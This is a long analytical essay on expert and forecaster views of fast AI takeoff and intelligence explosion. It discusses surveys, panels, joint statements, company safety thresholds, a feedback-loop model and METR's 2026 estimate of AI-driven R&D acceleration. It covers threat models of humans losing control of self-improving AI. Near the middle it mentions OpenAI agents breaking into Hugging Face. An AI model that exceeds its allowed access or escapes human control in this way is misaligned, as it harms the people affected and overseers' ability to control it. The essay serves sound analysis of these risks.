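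To measure progress, METR used effective compute, which combines spending on hardware with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. A threefold speed-up meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could outdo human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of the original gap apparently came from disagreement about whether AI would get that good in time, rather than about what would happen if it did.

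METR's eight experts gave a different answer under a stronger assumption. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold speed-up in progress was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This assumption is closer to the fast takeoff question, since HLMI could by definition replace AI researchers.

It is unclear whether that would be a fast takeoff. METR compares a year of progress at triple speed to the progress from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Two years would bring twice that much, and the panel didn't say whether that much progress beyond human level would make AI vastly better than the best people at nearly everything. The experts and superforecasters also disagreed strongly about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts'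 median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold speed-up didn't close the gap.

These "experts" weren't a sample of AI researchers. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant subject, and three more had done research in machine learning. METR describes the results as only suggestive, and with eight people, one person changing their mind can shift a median.

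LEAP, whose wording caused the dispute over "rapid" progress, is much larger. Its fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and was meant to probe whether AI that improves AI would lead to an explosion of capabilities. But the published highlights, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, are about indirect signs of one:

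- The median expert expected the share of new recruits at top technology companies with a year's experience or less to stay near 7% until 2040.
- The value of leading AI companies per employee would rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030.
- The capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030.

Superforecasters gave broadly similar answers. Where the two groups differed, experts tended to expect more progress.

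The panellists don't seem to expect superhuman AI by 2030. Still, these are median forecasts, and a panellist who gave a transformed economy a 30% chance could have made every one of them. They also depend mostly on when powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects HLMI in 2045 and superhuman AI in 2046 believes in a fast takeoff but would have no reason to forecast unusual changes in hiring before 2040.

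Outsiders suspect leaders in AI safety of believing in fast takeoff more often than they suspect any other group. A February 2026 survey of 59 of these leaders doesn't show whether they do, because it had no question about how soon superhuman AI would follow AGI. The survey covered when AGI would arrive (the median date was 2033), the risk of human extinction or disempowerment, and where money should go.

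### Whose judgement deserves more weight

Past accuracy is one way to judge between insiders, academics and forecasters when they disagree. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

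Some of the misses were large. LEAP's median expert expected the best AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. Most forecasters expected AI to manage software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 conference authors, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

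Company leaders have predicted AI progress well, but perhaps less well than Todd suggests. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months, which is up to three times as long. If the same error applied to takeoff, a leader's confident "two years" would mean two to six years, and only the bottom of that range counts as fast.

Other reviews of past forecasts found smaller errors. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The one serious miss was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Subject expertise also doesn't reliably beat general forecasting skill. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament on existential risks, and by mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting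 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Todd's comparison is more recent and covers the period in which AI progress sped up. But he chose which forecasts to discuss, and all of them concern benchmarks, revenue and similar measures before human-level AI. Anyone who tends to expect fast progress will score well during a period of fast progress, whether or not they understand what happens after human-level AI. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on output or employment, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a sudden transformation from rising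 test scores.

The record is still some evidence for a fast takeoff. Suppose the surprises of 2025 and 2026 were one and a half times as likely in a world heading for a fast takeoff as in one that isn't. Someone who started at 10%, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, should then move to about 14%. Moving from 10% to above 50% would require the surprises to be more than nine times as likely, and test scores alone can't provide evidence that strong.

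I would therefore be wrong to treat any one group as the authority.

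## What joint statements, expert panels and company policies show

The last published survey to ask AI researchers about a two-year takeoff dates from 2023, so people often turn to joint statements, panel reports and company policies for researchers' current views. These documents are recent and have famous names on them, but their signatories are not a random sample, and hardly any of the documents give a probability.

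### What a signature commits someone to

People who sign a joint statement accept its text, or at least don't object to it strongly enough to refuse. They may still disagree with each other about anything the text leaves open. Drafters usually want many signatures, so they choose wording that people with very different opinions can accept.

Suppose three engineers give fast takeoff probabilities of 5%, 40% and 90%. All three can honestly sign a statement that it "could" happen or that it is "a real risk", since most people would call a 5% chance of a house fire a real risk. Only the third can honestly sign a statement that it "will" happen. Three signatures under "could" therefore show that none of the engineers rules fast takeoff out. They don't show that each gives it at least 10%, the level that counts as taking it seriously on the graded scale.

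Most statements also include a request for action, and some people sign mainly because they support that request. An engineer who worries only about AI-designed viruses might sign a call for slower AI development that opens with self-improving AI, because a slowdown would also reduce the risk from viruses.

A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people were asked to sign. A thousand signatures would be half of those asked if the organisers wrote to 2,000 people, but only 5% if they wrote to 20,000. People who didn't sign may have thought the text was false or too weak, disliked the request, worried about their employer, or never opened the email. AI Impacts could compare the people who answered its survey with those who didn't, but readers of a petition usually can't make that comparison because they don't know whom the organisers asked.

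Expert panels at least have a known size. But someone picked the members, and a panel's report contains only what the members could agree to publish, or what the chairs thought the members agreed on.

### Expert panels from 2009 to 2026

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including leading researchers such as Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, and 19 of them met in California in February 2009. The panel's task included responding to Good's and Vinge's ideas.

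The clearest rejection of an intelligence explosion by any of the panels came from the AAAI panel. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", which they described as computers one day designing computers more intelligent than themselves. Their description had no time limit, so the panel's doubts covered slow versions as well as fast ones. One subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

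The panel's view is still hard to grade because Horvitz and Selman's interim report includes no vote or probabilities, and the word "overall" leaves room for exceptions. Some panellists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate how likely one was. The panel treated the idea as improbable but worth studying, at a time when AI scientists called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

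Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has appointed a new panel for each of its three reports. The 2016 panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. That judgement was about the near future, so someone could accept it and still expect a very fast takeoff in 2070.

Specialists who build AI or study its influence for a living wrote the 2021 report, according to Stanford University. Their forecasts didn't hold up well. In November 2026, the panel's current chair revisited them in a talk and asked why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how much AI would improve with more data and computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026). This is a reason to give less weight to insiders' doubts about AI progress in general, but it isn't evidence about progress beyond human level.

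The third AI100 report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired its 12-person panel, which included Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Lucy Smith, 2026) lists 12 key takeaways, none of which mentions self-improving AI or takeoff.

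Two of the takeaways come close to addressing fast takeoff. In one, the panel warns that developers are running short of the data and computing power that drove recent progress. That shortage could count against fast takeoff, but Constantin adds that the panel expects the next phase to depend more on smarter algorithms, which people who believe in a software-driven explosion think would cause it. In the other, the panel writes that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise us "just as much" as the last five. This conditional forecast describes steady progress rather than a sudden acceleration. The takeaways don't mention fast takeoff itself, but that doesn't mean the members reject it, since a panel split between believers and doubters might also leave it out.

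AAAI (2025) published the report of another presidential panel, one of whose 17 chapters covers AGI. Its most quoted result comes from a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of them thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This figure concerns how to reach human-level AI, although sceptics sometimes cite it against takeoff. A researcher who thinks a new idea is necessary might expect a faster takeoff than her colleagues, because one discovery could suddenly make all the existing hardware far more useful.

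Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, chaired an international report on AI safety that appeared in February 2026. Its writers considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance because AI had begun to speed up AI research. They did not predict that it would accelerate. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, but these advisers gave only technical feedback, so their involvement doesn't mean that those countries and organisations endorsed it.

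*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a similar division. Some observers thought researchers' use of AI looked like the start of Good's feedback loop. Others compared it to the arrival of modern programming languages or spreadsheets, which made people work faster without starting an intelligence explosion.

None of these panels, which met between 2009 and 2026, predicted a fast takeoff. They were openly sceptical at first, and later either treated rapid acceleration as one possibility among several or did not mention it.

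### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines.

The signatories write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They report this as the companies' belief, and only as a possibility. They add that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". This wording commits them to at least some acceleration from automated research, but it is as consistent with a 30% speed-up as with a thirtyfold one.

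The statement's main warning is of "a real risk" that AI will rapidly accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. This could happen without a fast takeoff. A six-year transition from human-level to superhuman AI might still be too fast for people to oversee, and people could lose control of a system no more capable than they were. The statement gives no timeframe, so an engineer who sees a 1% chance of superhuman AI within two years of HLMI could honestly sign it.

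Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, and some go much further than the text. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compares the critical point to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, thinks the companies are very close to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. His claim is about when such AI will arrive, not how fast it will improve afterwards. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to spread awareness of a "possible need" for coordination. Will Yager of Anthropic compares AI to splitting the atom because both could do great good and great harm. He wants the world to take its time, but doesn't mention self-improving AI.

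These people signed the same text for different reasons. Gao may well expect a fast takeoff, but his comment is evidence only of his own view, not the views of the other 1,170 signatories. Even if all 76 comments had predicted a fast takeoff, they would have come from only 6.5% of the signatories, and people with strong opinions are more likely to comment.

The 1,171 signatures also can't be converted into a share of company researchers, because the organisers don't state how many employees they asked or how many declined, and the list is open to people in other jobs, such as Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. But the list does weaken the idea that only a few eccentrics at these companies take runaway progress seriously. Academics told Field and colleagues that raising the subject could damage their reputations, but chief scientists at several competing companies have now raised it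 publicly.

Their employers' interests make the evidence harder to weigh. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development, and within a day leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slowdown only if its rivals did too. AI stocks fell that week, so the warnings weren't simply free advertising. But a company that warns that its product may soon improve itself is also telling customers how powerful the product is.

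Martin traces the wider alarm partly to OpenAI agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, and to people trying to use Claude for research that could help build biological weapons. Both involved existing systems, so alarm about them isn't evidence that people expect a fast takeoff.

### The paper by 22 authors

On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a paper on what would happen if AI took over the work of improving AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In their summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they are confident about the present but much more careful about the future.

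| Claim | The authors' wording |
|---|---|
| AI is taking over AI research | AI "is rapidly automating" it |
| AI will soon do all of it | "some experts think" that this "could" happen within a few years |
| This will cause an intelligence explosion | it "could lead to" one |
| The feedback will overcome obstacles such as diminishing returns | "preliminary evidence suggests" that it "could" |
| Superintelligent AI will follow quickly | "we might rapidly obtain" it |

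The authors make a plain assertion only in the first row, and they support it with figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the second row, they report a forecast by unnamed experts without adopting it. In the fourth, they go further than saying a powerful feedback loop "could" happen, because they think some evidence already favours one. A co-author could accept every row while giving an intelligence explosion a 25% chance.

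The authors define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. This is close to fast takeoff but not the same. If AI made five years of progress in six months and then slowed down, that would meet the definition, but it would be a fast takeoff only if those five years of progress took AI from human-level to vastly superhuman.

Co-authors normally take more responsibility for a text than people who sign a petition, so 22 authors may be better evidence than 22 signatures. But as Stan notes, they wrote in a personal capacity, and a programme at the University of Cambridge published the paper, so Pachocki's authorship doesn't mean that OpenAI endorses it. Not all of them are AI researchers. Hilary Greaves is a philosopher and Anton Korinek is an economist. Pachocki, Clark and Dawn Song, a computer scientist and Meta vice president, had also signed *Pacing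 the Frontier*, so adding the two lists together would count them twice.

In 2009 Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was one of the two chairs who reported the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. In 2026 he put his name to a paper urging governments to prepare for one. He may have changed his mind, but the 2009 report described the views of a group, which also wanted further research. He could have put his name to both documents if his own estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion had risen from, say, 2% to 20%, or if it had stayed at 10% throughout.

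Some press reports were less careful than the authors. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote that, according to the paper, AI models able to automate their own improvement "will create" an explosion, whereas Stan kept the paper's "could" from the first sentence on. Further down, Olson reported that the authors consider an explosion "far from certain" and listed things that could prevent it, such as limited computing power and slow training runs. Someone who read only the first few paragraphs would have seen a prediction that the authors never made.

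Other reports kept the "could" but dropped different qualifications. According to Stan, the authors wrote that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (Jeong Seung-pil, 2026) presented this as the researchers' own view that AI could automate most such projects within two years.

According to the headline of Dong Jing's Chinese article *"AI教父"Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a year of today's AI progress might in future take only five weeks. The figure comes from dividing 52 weeks by ten, for progress at ten times today's speed. The headline omits two conditions, that AI has taken over all AI research and that extra research effort remains about as productive as it has been. Under those conditions, the paper's authors calculate that AI could reach that speed roughly a year and a half after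 taking over the research.

Even if both conditions held, the calculation wouldn't show whether AI would go from human-level to vastly superhuman within two years. Suppose the speed of progress grew by a constant percentage each month until it reached ten times today's, then stayed there. The first two years would bring about eleven years of progress at today's rate. Whether that would be enough depends on the size of the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman AI, and people disagree about that as much as about the speed.

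Hinton also wrote, in a post of 3 October 2026 quoted by Dong, that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Hinton knows many leading researchers, so this is some evidence that opinion has shifted since 2023. But he gave no numbers, and researchers can believe an explosion could happen soon without expecting one. For example, his description would fit a researcher who used to think it impossible before 2060 and now gives it a 15% chance by 2030.

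### What company thresholds show

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each written a safety framework. Under these policies, if tests show that a model has reached a certain threshold of dangerous capability, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before going further. All three frameworks cover AI that does AI research. The companies revise them often, but the 2025 versions give examples of these thresholds.

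| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI can fit two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| Google DeepMind | AI has helped speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | AI can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |
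| OpenAI | AI helps each researcher as much as an excellent mid-career engineer would | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Crossing any of these thresholds would not in itself be a fast takeoff. At Anthropic's higher threshold, two years would bring as much progress as four years did at the earlier rate. At OpenAI's, two years would bring as much as ten did, if the speed-up lasted that long rather than several months. Several of the thresholds concern only the kind of work that AI can do, not the speed of progress. A company could announce that its model had crossed one of these while its scientists still expected the transition to superhuman AI to take decades.

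Setting a threshold also doesn't mean predicting that anything will cross it. American stock exchanges stop trading for the rest of the day if the S&P 500 index falls by 20%. That hasn't happened since the present rule took effect in 2013, and people don't read the rule as a prediction of a crash. The exchanges have it because such a fall is possible, would do great damage and would leave no time to work out a response.

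The same reasoning can justify a threshold even when the probability of disaster is very low. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on testing for automated research, and the tests would reliably prevent a disaster that would cost $20 billion. The tests are worth the money if the chance of disaster is above 0.1% a year. If every board member put the chance at 1%, the board would vote for the tests unanimously. An outsider who concluded from the vote that the board thought a disaster more likely than not would be overestimating the board's figure by a factor of at least fifty.

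Thresholds do show that a company regards automated AI research as a serious enough possibility to spend money and staff time on it. Anthropic is similarly cautious in *When AI builds itself*, writing that full self-improvement "might increase the risks" of people losing control of AI. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a White House memorandum, the European Union's AI Act and public statements by the leading companies all name AI that develops better AI as a key concern, though people can be deeply concerned about something they think will probably not happen.

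### Is belief in fast takeoff widespread?

In September 2026, the economics blogger Noah Smith published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay on self-improving AI. In his introduction, Smith described "a widespread belief" among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and AI safety people that there "will be" a fast takeoff as AI gets better at improving itself. He said he was agnostic about whether they were right, and he didn't cite a survey.

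The available evidence is against Smith's claim about AI researchers in general. In 2023, the median conference author gave a two-year takeoff only a 10% chance. The panels never predicted a fast takeoff, and *Pacing the Frontier* and the 22-author paper describe it only as a "real risk" or something that "could" happen. The same documents would support the weaker claim that many AI researchers believe there *could* be a fast takeoff.

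A view can be widespread without most researchers holding it, however. AI Impacts invited about 18,500 researchers to its 2023 survey. If a tenth of them expected a fast takeoff, which is about what the medians suggest, that would be some 1,850 people. Someone who spends time with AI companies would often meet people with this view, especially if they are more common there than at universities, and could easily conclude that the whole field agrees with them.

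There is less evidence about the other two groups. Nobody seems to have surveyed entrepreneurs on the question, and the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders didn't include it. Smith may be right about both groups, but his readers have only his impression as evidence.

Smith quoted a post about Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as a sign that many people in the industry think the moment is close. According to the post, Brown said that AI able to do AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. This is strong evidence that OpenAI is pursuing self-improving AI, but much weaker evidence that the people there expect a fast takeoff, because a company might make the same choice at a 20% chance of success if the reward were large enough.

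Smith's remark could also be more accurate for late 2026 than for 2023. Hinton thinks that leading researchers have changed their minds, and the chief scientists' signatures are consistent with that. But about four in ten conference authors would have to have changed their minds in three years for most to expect a fast takeoff, and no survey has yet checked whether they have.

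## Why researchers disagree, and what the measurements of 2026 add

Two researchers can agree that AI will soon take over AI research and still expect very different takeoffs. Each improvement makes the AI better at research, so the next one should come sooner. But it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. The speed of takeoff depends largely on which effect is stronger. Nobody knows which one is, although measurements from late 2026 have made some answers less likely.

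### A model of the feedback loop

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured so that when *A* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. If a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research, doubling *A* also doubles the company's research effort.

The return to research effort, λ (lambda), measures how much this extra effort helps. Twice the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. A second number, β (beta), measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the same effort produces progress at only 1/2^β of its earlier speed. Together they give:

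growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(λ − β)

If the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1, the extra effort more than makes up for the harder ideas, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table assumes that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling | Doublings in the first two years |
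|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 23 months | 2 weeks | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 35 months | 7 weeks | 5.3 |
| 1 | 60 months | 6 months | 4 |
| 0.7 | 182 months | 39 months | 3.1 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 15 years if *r* is 0.7 but less than three years if it is 1.2. Two people who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about takeoff because of a modest difference in *r*.

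An *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If going from human-level to superhuman AI takes ten doublings, an *r* of 1.2 gets AI there in 35 months, which is more than two years. If it takes only five, AI gets there in 23 months. Nobody knows how many doublings are needed. The speed also depends on the gap between λ and β, not just their ratio. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but the gap is smaller, so ten doublings take 45 months instead of 35.

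An *r* below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, because progress might start much faster. If *r* is 0.7 but the first doubling takes 24 days, AI completes ten doublings in two years, even though each one takes longer than the last. This could happen if companies automated their research quickly and got a large one-off jump in speed.

Researchers can try to estimate *r* from history. If research effort and software quality have both doubled every year, *r* is about 1. But companies keep most of these figures secret, and past effort included a growing supply of chips as well as people. If the chips account for half of the progress, and a takeoff has to run on a fixed supply of chips, the relevant *r* is half as large.

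The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If strength here means *r*, then *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and ten doublings would take roughly 170 to 300 years on the table's assumptions. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but one of his reasons is the exponentially growing resources that companies need to keep up the present pace. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, is more sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the evidence "could still go either way".

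### Bottlenecks

The usual objection to fast takeoff is that something other than research effort will limit progress, most often computing power for experiments. An AI system might generate a thousand ideas for improving a training method, but the company would have enough chips to test only a few at a time. In the extreme case, adding researchers would not speed up progress at all unless the company also added chips.

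People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, since they choose more promising ones, run them at a smaller scale and catch mistakes beforehand. How much this helps depends on how well thinking can replace testing. In a summary for GovAI of their September paper on an intelligence explosion, 22 researchers suggest that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on frontier AI. Suppose research labour grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. If labour and experiments were equally important and either could make up for the other, software would improve about 32 times as fast, the square root of a thousand.

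Davidson finds it more plausible that limited computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. That would rule out an explosion but not necessarily a fast takeoff. At five times today's pace, a doubling that now takes six months would take 1.2 months, and ten doublings would take a year if the pace held. Davidson also raises the possibility that some of the best new algorithms emerge only when companies train larger models. With a fixed supply of chips, companies would eventually stop finding new algorithms this way.

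Another objection is that judgement about research is harder to automate than writing code. In a model METR (2026) published in July, the effect on productivity depends on how far code can make up for judgement. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes coding a hundred times faster. If every project needs fixed amounts of code and judgement, researchers become only about twice as productive, because judgement still takes as long as before. If plentiful code can freely make up for scarce judgement, for instance by letting people try things instead of thinking them through, they become ten times as productive. In an intermediate case, they become 3.3 times as productive.

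This objection is stronger against early timelines than against fast takeoff, because HLMI has good research judgement by definition. If judgement takes until 2045 to automate, HLMI won't arrive before 2045, but a lack of judgement can't slow progress after HLMI arrives. The objection does matter to anyone who measures takeoff from weaker AI that can write code but can't choose projects.

Some tasks might stay slow even when AI does them perfectly. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, ten doublings would take at least 30 months. But developers can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further, giving it better tools or finding a cheaper way to run it. Better algorithms could also shorten the training runs or produce more than one doubling per run.

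A shortage of data could also limit progress. Developers have already used much of the good text on the internet, and the Stanford panel of November 2026 warned that data is running short. In mathematics and programming, AI can generate its own practice problems because a computer can check the answers. It is less clear how AI could learn to run a company or design a treaty this way, since the results may take years to appear. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research long before it is superhuman at nearly all intellectual work.

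Physical limits must eventually stop the loop, since no algorithm can extract unlimited intelligence from a fixed number of chips. Researchers disagree about how far away those limits are. A person hears or reads fewer than a billion words by the age of twenty, whereas leading models train on trillions. If software could learn from text as efficiently as people do, that alone would be at least a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings. Sceptics can fairly answer that children also learn from sight and touch, and are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. There may therefore be room for a takeoff, but the comparison does not show that AI could make these improvements quickly.

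### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until recently, people argued about the loop with little direct evidence. On 5 November 2026, the evaluators at METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They had eleven weeks of access to the company, during which they examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR says the link to wider abilities is uncertain.

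This conclusion rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

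METR then guessed, without measuring, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this reasoning because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

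The public data also fit other explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models in METR's report count against that. But dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. If that is right, part of the apparent doubling was a single jump that might not happen again.

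A new method can also speed up progress for a while, even if AI isn't doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The growth of total revenue can speed up even when no single company's growth does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up mostly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year throughout, became a larger share of the total. METR's estimate avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

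Anthropic's own estimates give METR's figure some support. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

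### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their own figures on how much research AI does. These figures are easy to overinterpret because they don't measure the speed of progress.

In the best-known measurement, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. To produce the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and grouped them into categories, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

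The 26% figure isn't an independent measurement, because a company's model graded its own contribution. Even if the grades are right, 26% is a poor measure of speed. If AI did that share of the work without taking any human time, and everything else took as long as before, researchers would work only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from work that people and AI do together.

OpenAI's figures are more detailed, but it is just as hard to work out from them how much faster research became. As of mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). An agent's workday may not be equivalent to a person's, so this doesn't mean that research had become four times as fast. The Rundown AI points out that experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the supply of computing power had also grown. More than half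 of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

In November, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The coding result was one of the agents' worst, which counts against the assumption that AI will master all the coding first and struggle only with judgement. People still decide which results to pursue, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't keep up with such figures.

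Researchers' impressions point in the same direction but are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant thought AI tools had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Speed can increase more than value when the extra work is less useful, as when someone writes three reports in the time of one but only one was worth writing. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey the company published. In response, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

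### From measurements to forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, used its main estimate to calculate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She got a factor much larger than two (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

AI progress comes from better software and more computing power. Suppose each used to contribute half. For total progress to become twice as fast while computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If these are equally important, tripling its speed without extra experiments takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of about four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to roughly ten, because faster progress uses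 up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

Nobody has measured this tenfold gain. It follows from an assumption about how labour and experiments combine, and small changes to that assumption change the result substantially. If software progress rose with labour to the power of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling progress would take about five times the labour. With a power of 0.3, it would take 39 times. The staff reports can't confirm Cotra's figure, because people's impressions of their own productivity are too unreliable to distinguish a factor of five from a factor of ten.

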